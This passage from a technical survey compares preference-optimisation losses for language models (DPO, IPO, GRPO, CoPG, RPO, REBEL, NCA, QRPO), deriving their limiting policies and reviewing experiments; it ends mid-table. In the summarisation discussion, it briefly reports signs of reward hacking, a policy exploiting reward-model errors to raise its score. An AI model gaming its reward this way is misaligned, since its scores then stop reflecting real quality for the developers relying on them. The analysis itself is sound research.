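Calandriello and colleagues also compared the online methods on a summarisation task, using a policy with 770 million parameters and win probabilities from a separate preference model. Of the coefficients they tried (0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10), the best was 1 for IPO and 5 for DPO. This ratio is close to the factor of four between the two losses when reward differences are small, but the grid is coarse, so it only weakly supports that factor. At its best setting, online IPO's summaries beat online DPO's 61% of the time, as judged by another language model, PaLM 2. This win rate measures preference, not $J$, so it doesn't show which policy was nearer to the reward optimum.

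### Repeated rounds with a moving reference

Developers sometimes update the reference policy between rounds as well as the data. Chen and colleagues model this with two mixing weights. The new reference is a geometric mixture of the current policy, with weight $\alpha$, and the original reference, with weight $1-\alpha$. The new data contain a share $\lambda$ from the current policy and $1-\lambda$ from a fixed source. In our notation, one round of IPO gives

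$$\log\pi_{t+1}(y)=\alpha\log\pi_t(y)+(1-\alpha)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+\frac{p(y\succ\mu_t)}{\beta}+\text{constant},$$

where $\mu_t$ is the mixed data distribution. Setting $\pi_{t+1}=\pi_t=\pi$ and rearranging gives a fixed point proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{p(y\succ\mu)/((1-\alpha)\beta)}.$$

A reference that partly follows the policy therefore has the same effect on the fixed point as a smaller KL coefficient. At $\alpha=0.77$, a nominal coefficient of 0.5 acts like 0.115, which is the best value for online IPO in the original bandit.

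If the reference follows the policy completely ($\alpha=1$), the log-ratio gaps accumulate from round to round. For strongly transitive preferences in which every response has a strict advantage over the next, Chen and colleagues prove that the policy eventually puts all its probability on the best response. With $\alpha<1$, the policy stops short of this, but it gets arbitrarily close as $\lambda/((1-\alpha)\beta)$ grows, as long as some data come from the fixed source.

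The bandit with rewards 2.5, 2 and 1 shows the collapse when all the data come from the current policy. After the first round the regret is 0.150, as before, and the next three rounds reduce it to 0.062, 0.018 and 0.0015. By then, the accumulated gaps have almost exactly cancelled IPO's scale error. The fifth round overshoots slightly, and after ten rounds the regret is back up to 0.069, on its way to the 0.175 of a policy that always chooses the best arm. The early improvement came from the moving reference, so the low regret after four rounds doesn't show that repeated sampling removed the bias.

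Maximising reward also leads to this collapse if the developer resets the reference to the new policy after each round. Every round adds $(R(y)-R(y'))/\beta$ to the log-odds of $y$ over $y'$, so after $n$ rounds the policy is the reward optimum for a coefficient of $\beta/n$, which becomes greedy as $n$ grows.

Repeated training can also oscillate instead of settling, and cyclic preferences are one cause. Suppose three responses beat one another in a cycle, each winning with probability $\frac12+m$, and that the fixed reference and the fixed data source are both uniform. Chen and colleagues show that the uniform policy, which is a fixed point, becomes unstable when

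$$\alpha^2+\frac{m^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2}>1.$$

Training then keeps shifting probability towards whichever response beats the currently most likely one, and never settles. This happens when $\beta$ is below about 0.17, if each response wins 80% of the time, the reference stays fixed and all data come from the current policy. With $\alpha=0.9$, the threshold rises to about 0.40.

They also prove that the process converges for any preferences if $\alpha+\frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\lVert P-\frac12\rVert<1$, where $P$ is the matrix of win probabilities and the norm is the largest factor by which $P-\frac12$ can stretch a vector. The online IPO example above meets this condition, with a left-hand side of 0.41.

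To test these predictions, Chen and colleagues built win probabilities from HelpSteer, a dataset that scores responses on several attributes. For each pair among four responses to a prompt, they picked an attribute at random and passed the difference in scores through the logistic function. This produced 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. In simulations of 3,000 rounds, larger values of $\alpha$ and $\lambda/\beta$ generally led to stronger oscillation in the cyclic cases and greater concentration in the transitive ones. The simulations used policies over four fixed responses, not language models. Some of the cycles arise because different pairs were compared on different attributes, so the 118 cases don't measure how often people's preferences are cyclic.

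### A reinforcement learning method that optimises preferences

Giving an algorithm numerical rewards does not guarantee that it uses their size. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1-Zero reasoning model, samples a group of $K$ responses to each prompt and scores them with a reward function. It then computes an advantage for each response, which determines how strongly the update raises or lowers that response's probability:

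$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}.$$

For a group of two with rewards 2.5 and 2, the mean is 2.25 and each reward is 0.25 away from it. The standard deviation is also 0.25, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The advantages would also be +1 and −1 if the rewards were 2.5 and −10.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that, for groups of two, averaging a response's advantage over its possible partners gives the probability that it wins minus the probability that it loses, or $2p(y\succ\pi)-1$. Apart from constants, this is the payoff in the Nash game. If rewards are deterministic, the response with the higher reward always wins, so GRPO with pairs optimises preferences with hard labels.

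Its penalty differs from the one in $J$, too. GRPO uses an estimate of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ whose average is correct when the samples come from the current policy. But the update holds the samples fixed when it differentiates the estimate, and the result is the gradient of the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. Ignoring clipping, a feature that limits the size of each update, every response with positive probability at a stationary policy satisfies

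$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1-A(y)/\beta},$$

where $A(y)$ is the average advantage of $y$ in groups from that policy. This replaces the exponential that appears in both $\pi^*$ and the IPO optimum.

Vojnovic and Yun solve the equation for the case of two possible responses. The table shows how often each method gives the better response, calculated from their formulas with $\beta=0.5$ and equal reference probabilities.

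| Method | Reward difference 0.1 | Reward difference 0.5 | Reward difference 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward optimum | 55% | 73% | 99.97% |
| IPO, sampled labels | 51% | 56% | 72% |
| GRPO, groups of two | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| GRPO, very large groups | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Larger groups therefore don't help when a prompt has only two possible responses. The standard deviation grows in proportion to the reward difference, so dividing by it completely removes the effect of the difference's size. In the earlier example of two prompts with reward differences of 4 and 0.5, GRPO would learn the same odds on both, as IPO does with hard labels.

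Groups of three or more responses preserve some information about the size of reward gaps. As $K$ grows, the advantage approaches $(R(y)-\mathbb{E}_\pi[R])/\text{std}_\pi(R)$, which is linear in the reward, so it preserves the ratios between reward gaps within a prompt. Vojnovic and Yun interpret dividing by the standard deviation as changing the KL coefficient to $\beta$ times the policy's reward standard deviation. This effective coefficient differs between prompts and shrinks as the policy concentrates on one response.

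Small groups mix the two kinds of information. If a group of three contains the arms with rewards 2.5, 2 and 1, the advantages are 1.07, 0.27 and −1.34, and the gaps between them are proportional to the gaps between the rewards. If the group contains the best arm twice and one other arm, the advantages are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41, whether the other arm has a reward of 2 or 1.

Replacing the reverse penalty with the ordinary KL divergence doesn't solve the problem. With two responses, very large groups and equal reference probabilities, the policy then has a stationary point short of always giving the better response only if $\beta$ is at least about 1.5. As the policy concentrates, the standard deviation falls, which weakens the penalty and allows further concentration. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO recovers the usual reward objective if it also stops dividing by the standard deviation. The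 reward term keeps a factor of $1-1/K$, where $K$ is the group size, so groups of two behave as if $\beta$ were twice as large, and groups of eight as if it were 14% larger.

### When the reward itself depends on the group

Subtracting the group mean is harmless in that last calculation because each reward depends only on its own response. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that also depend on the other responses in the group, such as a bonus for differing from them. Its main results leave out the KL penalty and the division by the standard deviation, so the effects come only from subtracting the group mean.

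Each response in such a group affects the rewards of the others. To maximise the group's average reward, the update should give that effect the same weight as the response's own reward. Gao and colleagues prove that GRPO instead gives it a weight of $-1/(K-1)$ in a group of $K$, so GRPO favours responses that lower the others' rewards. In a group of two, both responses receive the same bonus for differing from each other, and the bonus cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean.

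Gao and colleagues derive the exact policy at which training stops for some rewards. Suppose four answers have qualities 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and a response's reward is the quality of its answer plus the fraction of the other responses in its group that give a different answer. The policy that maximises the group's average reward uses all four answers, with probabilities of 0.54, 0.29, 0.14 and 0.04. GRPO with groups of four converges to a policy that gives the best answer with probability 0.875 and the second best with probability 0.125. With groups of two, it converges to always giving the best answer. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on multiple-choice prompts with this type of reward. In all 12 runs with a closed-form prediction, the absolute errors in the final probabilities of the four answers summed to no more than 0.018.

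Dividing by the standard deviation shifts these end points again. There is no closed form for groups larger than two, so the best answer has to be calculated numerically. For groups of four it is 0.69, and the trained model reached 0.695.

One group-dependent reward is the share of the group that a response beats, which is a preference by construction. If ties count as half a win for each response, these shares always average one half, so no policy can raise the group's average reward. GRPO still trains on them, with an extra factor of $K/(K-1)$, and raises the probability of responses that usually beat the policy's other responses. Without a KL penalty, its average update has the same direction as self-play in the preference game.

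## How can a reward be optimised directly from pairs of responses?

IPO trains on pairs of responses with a squared loss, and its bias comes from the fixed target in that loss. If we keep the pairs and the squared loss but replace the target with the reward difference divided by $\beta$, the minimum of the loss moves to the reward optimum $\pi^*$. Several groups proposed losses of this kind in 2024. One was CoPG, which Flet-Berliac and colleagues used to reach zero regret in the three-armed bandit.

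### Regressing on reward differences

Taking the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=R(y)-\beta\log Z.$$

The constant $Z$ is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it exactly for a language model. But subtracting the same equation for a second response to the prompt cancels it and leaves the relation given earlier:

$$\beta\,h_{\pi^*}(y,y')=R(y)-R(y').$$

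Write $\Delta R$ for the right-hand side. Squaring the error in this equation gives a loss that needs only the two scores and the two models' probabilities for the stored responses:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\big(\Delta R-\beta\,h_\pi(y,y')\big)^2\big].$$

This loss is never negative, and it is zero at $\pi^*$. Any policy with zero loss must give every pair of responses the same odds as $\pi^*$, and since both policies' probabilities sum to one, they are the same policy. This is true however often each pair occurs, as long as every response can occur.

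IPO's limit does depend on those frequencies, because no policy can meet all of IPO's targets at once in the bandit with rewards 2.5, 2 and 1. A policy can, however, fit the reward differences of all three pairs, even if the worst arm makes up 80% of the data, because the differences of 0.5 and 1 add up to the third, 1.5.

The data don't need to contain every pair either. If they compare $a$ with $b$ and $b$ with $c$, the gap between $a$ and $c$ follows from the other two gaps. Scoring two pairs once each is therefore enough to determine $\pi^*$ in this bandit, whereas DPO would need many sampled labels for each pair.

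Multiplying the IPO loss by $\beta^2$ gives $(\frac12-\beta h_\pi)^2$, which is the loss above with every reward difference set to ½. Fisch and colleagues, who call the regression "reward model distillation", obtain IPO by giving the winner a reward of 1 and the loser 0. The difference is then 1, which corresponds to IPO with coefficient $\beta/2$.

### Contrastive Policy Gradient

Flet-Berliac and colleagues arrived at the same regression from reinforcement learning. They start with the regularised reward,

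$$R^\pi_\beta(y)=R(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

whose average over the policy's own responses is $J(\pi)$. For a pair of responses, CoPG maximises

$$\ell(y,y')=\Big(\Delta R-\frac\beta2h_\pi(y,y')\Big)\,h_\pi(y,y').$$

The reward difference here multiplies a difference in log-probabilities, as in a policy gradient. Completing the square shows that the expression is also a regression:

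$$\ell(y,y')=\frac{(\Delta R)^2}{2\beta}-\frac{(\Delta R-\beta h_\pi(y,y'))^2}{2\beta}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, so maximising $\ell$ means minimising the squared error. This is the main step in the proof of their Theorem 1, and the rest is the argument about odds above. The theorem assumes that the two responses are drawn independently from distributions $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, which may differ, and that each distribution can produce exactly the responses that the reference policy can. Under these assumptions, $\pi^*$ is the unique maximiser of $\ell$.

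The factor ½ in $\ell$ disappears on differentiation because $h_\pi$ occurs twice:

$$\nabla\ell=\big(R^\pi_\beta(y)-R^\pi_\beta(y')\big)\big(\nabla\log\pi(y)-\nabla\log\pi(y')\big).$$

For example, suppose the policy takes one step on the pair $a$ and $c$, with rewards 2.5 and 1 and $\beta=0.5$. The policy has one logit per arm and starts uniform, so the log-ratios are zero and the first bracket is the difference in rewards, 1.5. The second bracket is +1 for the logit of $a$, −1 for $c$ and 0 for $b$. With a step size of 0.1, the logit of $a$ rises by 0.15 and the logit of $c$ falls by 0.15. The probabilities of $a$, $b$ and $c$ change from a third each to 0.384, 0.331 and 0.285.

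The gap between $a$ and $c$ is now 0.3, a tenth of the 3 that $\pi^*$ requires. The first bracket has shrunk to $1.5-0.5\times0.3=1.35$, and each further step closes another tenth of the remaining distance. If the gap were 4, the bracket would be −0.5 and the step would make the better response less likely, a correction that DPO on hard labels never makes.

Averaged over pairs that the current policy generates, the CoPG gradient equals $2\nabla J$, twice the ordinary policy gradient. On a single such pair, it matches the gradient of REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses and compares each one's regularised reward with the average of the others'. With two responses, that average is the other response's regularised reward. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, derive the same correspondence for larger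 groups of responses sampled from the current policy. The usual derivation of RLOO requires such fresh samples, but CoPG's theorem also justifies using the two-response gradient on stored responses.

The link to IPO mentioned earlier also follows from CoPG's gradient. With rewards of +¼ and −¼, the gradient's first bracket becomes $\frac12-\beta h_\pi$, so the gradient equals $-\beta/2$ times that of the IPO loss. The sign is negative because CoPG maximises and IPO minimises.

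### Why stored responses need the right baseline

A policy gradient usually subtracts a baseline $B$ from the reward before multiplying by $\nabla\log\pi(y)$. With fresh responses, any constant works, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla\log\pi(y)]=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y)=\nabla 1=0.$$

When responses are sampled from the policy, the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero, so the choice of a constant baseline $B$ affects only the noise in the update. This average is generally not zero when the responses come from stored data with distribution $\mu$. For a policy $\pi$ with one logit per response, it is $\mu-\pi$, so the baseline adds $-B(\mu-\pi)$ to the update. A positive baseline therefore pushes the policy away from the data distribution, and a negative one pulls it closer.

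Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this result for reward maximisation without a KL penalty in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*. A baseline $B$ adds $-B\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$ to the loss that the update implicitly minimises. They also show that when all rewards are positive and there is no baseline, the policy moves towards a version of $\mu$ that weights each response by its reward. On the bandit's data, that version still chooses the worst arm 65% of the time.

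With the KL penalty included, we can check which baselines leave the policy at $\pi^*$ once it gets there. The regularised reward of every response under $\pi^*$ is the same, $\beta\log Z$, which is 2.125 in the bandit. The average update at $\pi^*$ is therefore

$$(\beta\log Z-B)(\mu-\pi^*),$$

and unless the data already follow $\pi^*$, it vanishes only if $B=\beta\log Z$. Without a baseline, the update pulls the policy back towards the data, which explains the poor result of that method in the bandit.

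CoPG's baseline for a response from one distribution is the average regularised reward under the other. At $\pi^*$ this average is $\beta\log Z$, whatever the two distributions are, so the constant does not have to be known in advance. A single response from the data is enough to estimate the baseline, so CoPG uses the other response in the pair.

The value baseline that Flet-Berliac and colleagues tested is the policy's average reward without the KL penalty. At $\pi^*$ this is 2.318, which is too high by 0.193 because the penalty is left out. We calculate that training with this baseline converges to a policy that is greedier than $\pi^*$, with probabilities of about 0.81, 0.17 and 0.02 and a regret of 0.015.

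The CoPG paper states that the baseline must be the contrastive one. That is true if the update is to be the gradient of the CoPG loss, but subtracting $J(\pi)$, which includes the penalty, also gives the right end point. If the policy has one logit per response, $\pi^*$ is then the only policy with all probabilities positive at which the average update is zero. However, estimating $J(\pi)$ requires responses from the current policy, which CoPG avoids.

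### The smallest repair to DPO

DPO can use the scores too, by training on win probabilities computed from them instead of on winners. Such a probability is called a soft label, and the loss on a pair becomes

$$-\sigma(\Delta R)\log\sigma(\beta h_\pi)-\big(1-\sigma(\Delta R)\big)\log\sigma(-\beta h_\pi).$$

This is the average DPO loss over infinitely many sampled labels for the pair, so $\pi^*$ again minimises it. For rewards of 2.5 and 2, a single soft label of 0.622 replaces all of these sampled labels and removes their noise. Adapting an existing DPO trainer takes a few lines of code.

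The label must vary with the reward difference. Conservative DPO (cDPO) also uses soft labels, but gives every pair the same one. A constant label of 0.9 stops the implicit reward difference from growing without limit, but DPO then fits a difference of $\log 9$, about 2.2, whether the true one is 0.1 or 10.

The soft-label loss and the squared loss have the same minimum, but training approaches it at different speeds. Suppose the true reward difference is 4 and the policy's implicit difference has reached 3. The squared loss gives an update proportional to the remaining error, which is 1. The soft-label update is proportional to $\sigma(4)-\sigma(3)$, which is only 0.029, so the last part of a large gap takes much longer to learn. For the same reason, the soft-label loss gives large differences less weight when the policy cannot fit every pair.

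### Other losses that use the scores

Reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO) covers both losses. Sun and colleagues fit the implicit reward difference to $\eta\,\Delta R$, where the developer chooses the scale $\eta$, and measure the error either as a squared distance or as a KL divergence between two win probabilities. The KL version is DPO with the soft label $\sigma(\eta\,\Delta R)$. Both versions lead to the reward optimum for coefficient $\beta/\eta$. IPO is the squared version with every target set to ½, and hard-label DPO is the KL version with every target set to infinity.

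RPO fits whatever score it is given. Sun and colleagues include DNO in the framework, where the score is a response's average probability of being preferred to the policy's own responses. The loss then still optimises preferences, even though it regresses on numerical scores.

*REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses the squared loss in repeated rounds, replacing the reference policy in $h_\pi$ with the policy from the previous round. Each round needs new pairs of responses, one from the current policy and the other from either the same policy or a fixed dataset. If the regression is exact, each round multiplies the policy by $e^{R(y)/\beta}$ and renormalises it, which is mirror descent. After $n$ rounds, the policy is the reward optimum for coefficient $\beta/n$, as with any reward maximiser whose reference moves. To get a final coefficient of 0.5, one could run four rounds with $\beta=2$,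 but would then have to stop because further rounds would lower it.

Chen, He and colleagues (2024) extend soft labels to groups of $K$ responses in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*. Their InfoNCA loss gives each response in the group a share proportional to $e^{R/T}$, where $T$ is a temperature, and trains the policy's implicit rewards to reproduce these shares. With two responses, this is DPO with the soft label $\sigma(\Delta R/T)$, and as $T$ goes to zero it becomes DPO with hard labels. Since the constant $Z$ cancels within each group, any group size of at least two leads to the reward optimum for coefficient $\beta T$. This optimum depends on $\beta$ and $T$ only through their product, so a developer can reach the same optima by tuning just one of them.

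Their second loss, NCA, fits each response's own log-ratio instead of the differences between responses. This is meant to prevent the fall, described earlier, in the probability of preferred responses. But the constant $Z$ no longer cancels, so NCA estimates it from the $K$ responses in the group.

The theorem that NCA reaches the reward optimum uses the exact $Z$. With the estimate, the limit is different. Suppose that the responses come from the reference policy and $\beta=1$ in the implicit reward, so that $T$ plays the part of the KL coefficient. By our calculation, the loss is smallest when each response's probability is its reference probability times $K$ times its average share of a group. With $K=2$, that share is the Bradley–Terry probability of beating the other response, so the limiting policy is

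$$\pi(y)=2\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p(y\succ\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A method that starts from explicit rewards thus arrives at the preference score. For rewards of 2.5 and 2 with $T=0.5$ and equal reference probabilities, the method produces the better response 62% of the time instead of 73%. No response can become more than $K$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so the error can be large when a very good response is rare, though it shrinks as the groups grow.

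Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) avoids estimating $Z$ by changing the reward. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, first explain why estimation is so hard. The sum gives enormous weight to rare responses with very high rewards, and if rewards under the reference policy follow a standard normal distribution and $\beta=0.1$, a usable estimate takes around $10^{40}$ samples. They therefore replace each reward by its quantile, the share of reference responses whose reward is no higher. Quantiles of a continuous quantity are uniform between 0 and 1, so the new constant is known exactly:

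$$Z_q=\int_0^1e^{u/\beta}\,du=\beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big).$$

QRPO can then train on single responses by minimising the squared error between $\beta$ times the response's log-ratio and the quantile minus $\beta\log Z_q$. The responses may come from any distribution, but the developer must also generate and score reference responses for each prompt to estimate the quantiles.

In this basic form, QRPO optimises a response's rank rather than its reward. If no two responses tie, the quantile is the probability that a response beats one drawn from the reference policy under hard labels. QRPO therefore has the same limit as IPO trained on hard-labelled pairs from the reference policy. In the three-armed bandit, the quantiles are 1, ⅔ and ⅓. The gaps between them are the same as those between IPO's hard-label scores, and at $\beta=0.5$ the regret is again 0.059.

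Matrenok and colleagues allow a transformation of the quantile, which can stretch the differences between ranks while keeping the constant computable. A single transformation for all prompts still treats a prompt where rewards differ by 0.5 the same as one where they differ by 4. Restoring the original rewards would require a separate transformation for each prompt, and computing its constant would require knowing the upper tail of that prompt's rewards, which is the original difficulty.

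The table gives each method's limit with unlimited data, full coverage and an unrestricted policy.

| Method | What the loss fits | Data needed | Limiting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPG and reward model distillation | Reward differences | Scored pairs from any source | $\pi^*$ |
| DPO with soft labels $\sigma(\Delta R)$ | Win probabilities | Scored pairs from any source | $\pi^*$ |
| RPO | Reward differences times $\eta$ | Scored pairs or groups | Reward optimum for $\beta/\eta$ |
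| REBEL, $n$ rounds | Reward differences, relative to the previous policy | New scored pairs each round | Reward optimum for $\beta/n$ |
| InfoNCA | Shares proportional to $e^{R/T}$ | Scored groups of two or more | Reward optimum for $\beta T$ |
| NCA with $\beta=1$ | Each response's log-ratio, with $Z$ estimated | Scored groups from the reference policy | Reward optimum for $T$, only as groups become large |
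| QRPO, basic form | Each response's quantile | Scored responses, plus reference samples for each prompt | $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\text{quantile}/\beta}$ |

### Responses missing from the data

The earlier example from Azar and colleagues, which leaves one of three responses out of the data, also applies to reward regression. If the bandit's data contain only $a$ and $b$, a policy that gives $c$ 99% of the time can have zero loss.

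The final policy then depends on the starting point and the model. If training starts from a uniform policy with one logit per arm, the regression raises the logit of $a$ by 0.5, lowers that of $b$ by 0.5 and does not change that of $c$. The final probability of $c$ is 31%, compared with 3.5% at the reward optimum, and the regret is 0.218. In a language model, an unseen response shares parameters with the seen ones, so its probability may rise or fall.

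The pairs must also connect all the responses. If $a$ is compared only with $b$, and $c$ only with a fourth response $d$, the data include every response but don't determine the odds between a response in one pair and a response in the other. This problem doesn't arise when the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from distributions with full support, but a real dataset with one pair per prompt connects only the two responses in that pair.

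Fitting absolute log-ratios helps with missing responses if $Z$ is known. The bandit's regression would then assign 0.705 to $a$ and 0.259 to $b$, which leaves the correct 0.035 for $c$. Matrenok and colleagues prefer absolute targets for a similar reason. Methods based on differences can lower the probabilities of both responses in a pair, and the lost probability can move to responses outside the data. With thousands of missing responses, however, absolute targets determine only their total probability, not how the policy divides it among them.

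### Errors in the reward model

Any method that reaches $\pi^*$ has optimised the reward model's scores, including any mistakes in them. If the reward model overrates one response by $\varepsilon$, the odds of that response against any other rise by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.06$, the coefficient that Flet-Berliac and colleagues chose for CoPG on summaries, an error of 0.5 makes the odds about 4,200 times too high. They note that only the KL penalty protects their method against such errors.

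Fisch and colleagues add some protection by training against a family of plausible reward models. For each model, they subtract the reference policy's average reward and the KL penalty from the policy's average reward. They then maximise the lowest of these values. In practice, they regress on the reward differences of whichever model the policy currently matches best and add a penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$.

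They justify this with a theorem that the solution is the reward optimum of one of the models, the one closest to the reference policy in that divergence. The theorem requires the family of models to include the averages of its members. For example, if the family has only two models, which favour opposite responses by the same amount, and the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, the policy with the best worst case is the reference policy, which is neither model's optimum. Any protection also depends on at least one model in the family being roughly right, and a family that is too broad keeps the policy near the reference.

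### Policies that cannot fit every pair

Using the scores does little for a policy with too few parameters. In the one-parameter example by Gopalan and colleagues, the reward regression moves away from the best response, response 2, when

$$n_{13}>2n_{12}+2n_{23},$$

where $n_{ij}$ is again the number of comparisons between responses $i$ and $j$. The pair of responses 1 and 3 has to make up more than 67% of the data, compared with 65% for DPO when the other two pairs are equally common. Once no policy in the family can match every reward difference, the frequencies of the pairs matter again.

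CoPG loses this dependence when the current policy generates both responses in each pair. The average gradient is then $2\nabla J$ for any set of parameters, so training performs gradient ascent on $J$ itself within the policies that the model can represent. In the example, training would move in the right direction from a uniform start, because all three pairs would be equally common. However, the developer has to generate new responses throughout training, which stored pairs were meant to avoid.

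## Does the bias show up when language models are trained?

The evidence is mixed. In 2024, Flet-Berliac and colleagues trained language models on a reward model's scores and on labels derived from those scores, and training on the scores gave better results. Two larger comparisons from 2025 tested essentially the same score-based loss, and DPO on hard labels matched or beat it. All three studies tuned the KL coefficient separately for each method and then compared average reward. That procedure removes scale error and hides some of the harm hard labels do.

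### The summarisation and dialogue tests

Flet-Berliac and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on human-written summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and used the result as the reference policy. They also trained a reward model on pairs of summaries that people had ranked. The reward model's ranking matched the human choice on 89.1% of training pairs and 72.8% of validation pairs. They then treated its scores as the ground truth.

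The training pairs were relabelled so that the higher-scoring summary was always the preferred one, which must have changed about 11% of the labels. DPO and IPO trained on these labels, and CoPG trained on the scores. Each method was run with six KL coefficients, for two epochs (about 1,200 steps) per run. Final reward was highest with a coefficient of 0.06 for CoPG, 0.1 for DPO and 0.01 for IPO.

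CoPG and DPO both became unstable when the coefficient was too low. With CoPG, the reward of the generated summaries dropped while the validation loss still looked healthy. IPO showed no such drop, even at a coefficient of 0.003.

They then retrained each method with its best coefficient and scored summaries for 1,024 validation prompts. CoPG's reward rose fastest and reached the highest level, with IPO second and DPO last. On HH, a dataset of dialogues with an AI assistant, CoPG also achieved higher rewards at a lower KL divergence, but that plot uses only one coefficient per method, the weakness described earlier.

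The difference between CoPG and IPO is more informative because both fit a squared loss to the same pairs and differ only in the target. At its best coefficient, IPO's target for the log-ratio gap is 50 on every pair. CoPG's target is the reward difference divided by 0.06, which is also 50 for a difference of 3 but only about 8 for a difference of 0.5. No single IPO coefficient matches both, so CoPG's lead over a tuned IPO is what we would expect from shape error. But Flet-Berliac and colleagues describe only one final run per method, so chance may account for part of the lead.

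### Why DPO came last

Flet-Berliac and colleagues attribute DPO's result to limited data. They argue that the pairs follow the Bradley–Terry model because the reward model ranked them, and that DPO would need several rankings of the same pair to converge to the right solution.

This explanation doesn't fit their labels. The summary with the higher reward-model score always wins, so ranking a pair again would repeat the same hard label. DPO would converge as they describe if they had drawn the winners at random with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, as they did in the bandit.

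Training for a second epoch on the same hard labels may have hurt DPO too, since its loss keeps falling as the gaps widen. In one of the two examples in their appendix, DPO's summary is normal after 900 steps but ends in a long string of question marks and exclamation marks after 1,200. They mention signs of reward hacking, where a policy exploits errors in the reward model, after two epochs. They don't give this summary's score, so it is unclear whether it is an example. DPO can also shift probability to text that nobody compared, as described earlier, which could produce such a summary even without a high score.

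We can't tell from the final scores which method produced the best summaries. The same reward model supplied both the training signal and the scores, so a policy that learned to exploit the reward model's errors would look better than it was. Flet-Berliac and colleagues acknowledge this and say they use the reward model only to test whether CoPG can optimise a given reward.

### A larger test with a fixed judge

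Sun and colleagues at Nvidia ran a more controlled comparison in early 2025. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and 70B on example answers, then sampled several responses from each resulting model for 120,000 user prompts. They scored the responses with Nemotron-4-340B-RM, a reward model with 340 billion parameters, and paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with a random one for training. After training, they used the same reward model to score each model's answers to 1,024 new prompts.

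For pairs, their squared loss is the same as CoPG's. Their soft-label loss is DPO with the label $\sigma(\eta\,\Delta R)$, where $\eta$ scales the reward difference. "Online" in the table means the policy generated new responses during training.

| Training method | Responses per prompt | Average reward, 8B | Average reward, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 5.284 | 5.469 |
| DPO, hard labels | 2 | 5.503 | 5.805 |
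| DPO, soft labels | 2 | 5.496 | 5.774 |
| Squared loss on reward differences | 2 | 5.448 | 5.710 |
| Soft labels | 4 | 5.525 | 5.788 |
| Squared loss | 4 | 5.445 | 5.740 |
| Soft labels, online | 4 | 5.660 | 5.916 |
| Squared loss, online (RLOO) | 4 | 5.617 | 5.796 |

The 8B results are averages over three runs, with 95% confidence intervals of ±0.03 or less. The 70B results come from single runs. DPO did equally well with hard and soft labels on the 8B model, and slightly better with hard labels on the 70B model. The squared loss gained about three quarters as much reward as hard-label DPO, the opposite of their order in the summarisation test.

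The soft-label loss and the squared loss both use scores and have the same family of optima, yet their results differ more than those of hard and soft labels. With two stored responses per prompt, soft labels beat the squared loss by 0.048 on the 8B model and 0.064 on the 70B model, while hard labels beat soft labels by 0.007 and 0.031. How a loss behaves during training therefore seems to have mattered more here than whether it used the size of the reward difference.

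Several features of the experiment could still hide a bias. Sun and colleagues tried values of $\eta$ from 1 to 100 but do not report which one the table uses. For a reward difference of 0.5, the soft label is 62% at $\eta=1$, 99.3% at $\eta=10$ and practically 100% at $\eta=100$. At the higher values, the soft-label loss is almost the same as the hard-label DPO loss, so the two methods would perform alike whether or not hard labels cause harm.

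The search ranges also favoured soft labels over the squared loss. The optimum of the soft-label loss depends on $\beta/\eta$, which could go as low as 0.00001. For the squared loss, Sun and colleagues fixed $\eta$ at 1 and tried coefficients between 0.003 and 0.1. The soft-label models could therefore move much further from the reference policy to increase reward. A comparison at equal KL divergence would correct for this, but Sun and colleagues plot the divergence only for online training.

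Average reward is also the wrong measure for detecting a failure to maximise $J$. At $\beta=0.5$ in the three-armed bandit, DPO on hard labels has a higher average reward than the reward optimum (2.5 against 2.318), despite its regret. Hard labels push a policy towards greedy behaviour, so a test that picks the coefficient with the highest reward and ignores the penalty can favour the failure it is meant to detect.

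Differences in design may explain why DPO did so much better here than in the summarisation test. Sun and colleagues trained for one epoch instead of two and kept the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, which limits the damage from gaps that keep growing. They also paired the best of several responses with a random one, which suits hard labels because the best response will often win by a clear margin. The summarisation pairs came from an existing dataset that nobody had selected for large reward differences.

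### A second comparison, and what its winner optimised

Matrenok and colleagues also used a single reward model, ArmoRM, to choose the winners for DPO and to supply the scores for REBEL and their own method, QRPO. They trained 225 models per method, varying the starting model, the dataset, the source of the responses and the hyperparameters. They ran REBEL with a fixed reference policy, so its objective is also the squared loss on reward differences.

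The table gives the average ArmoRM score of each method's best model on held-out prompts, adjusted for the length of the responses.

| Starting model and dataset | Before training | DPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
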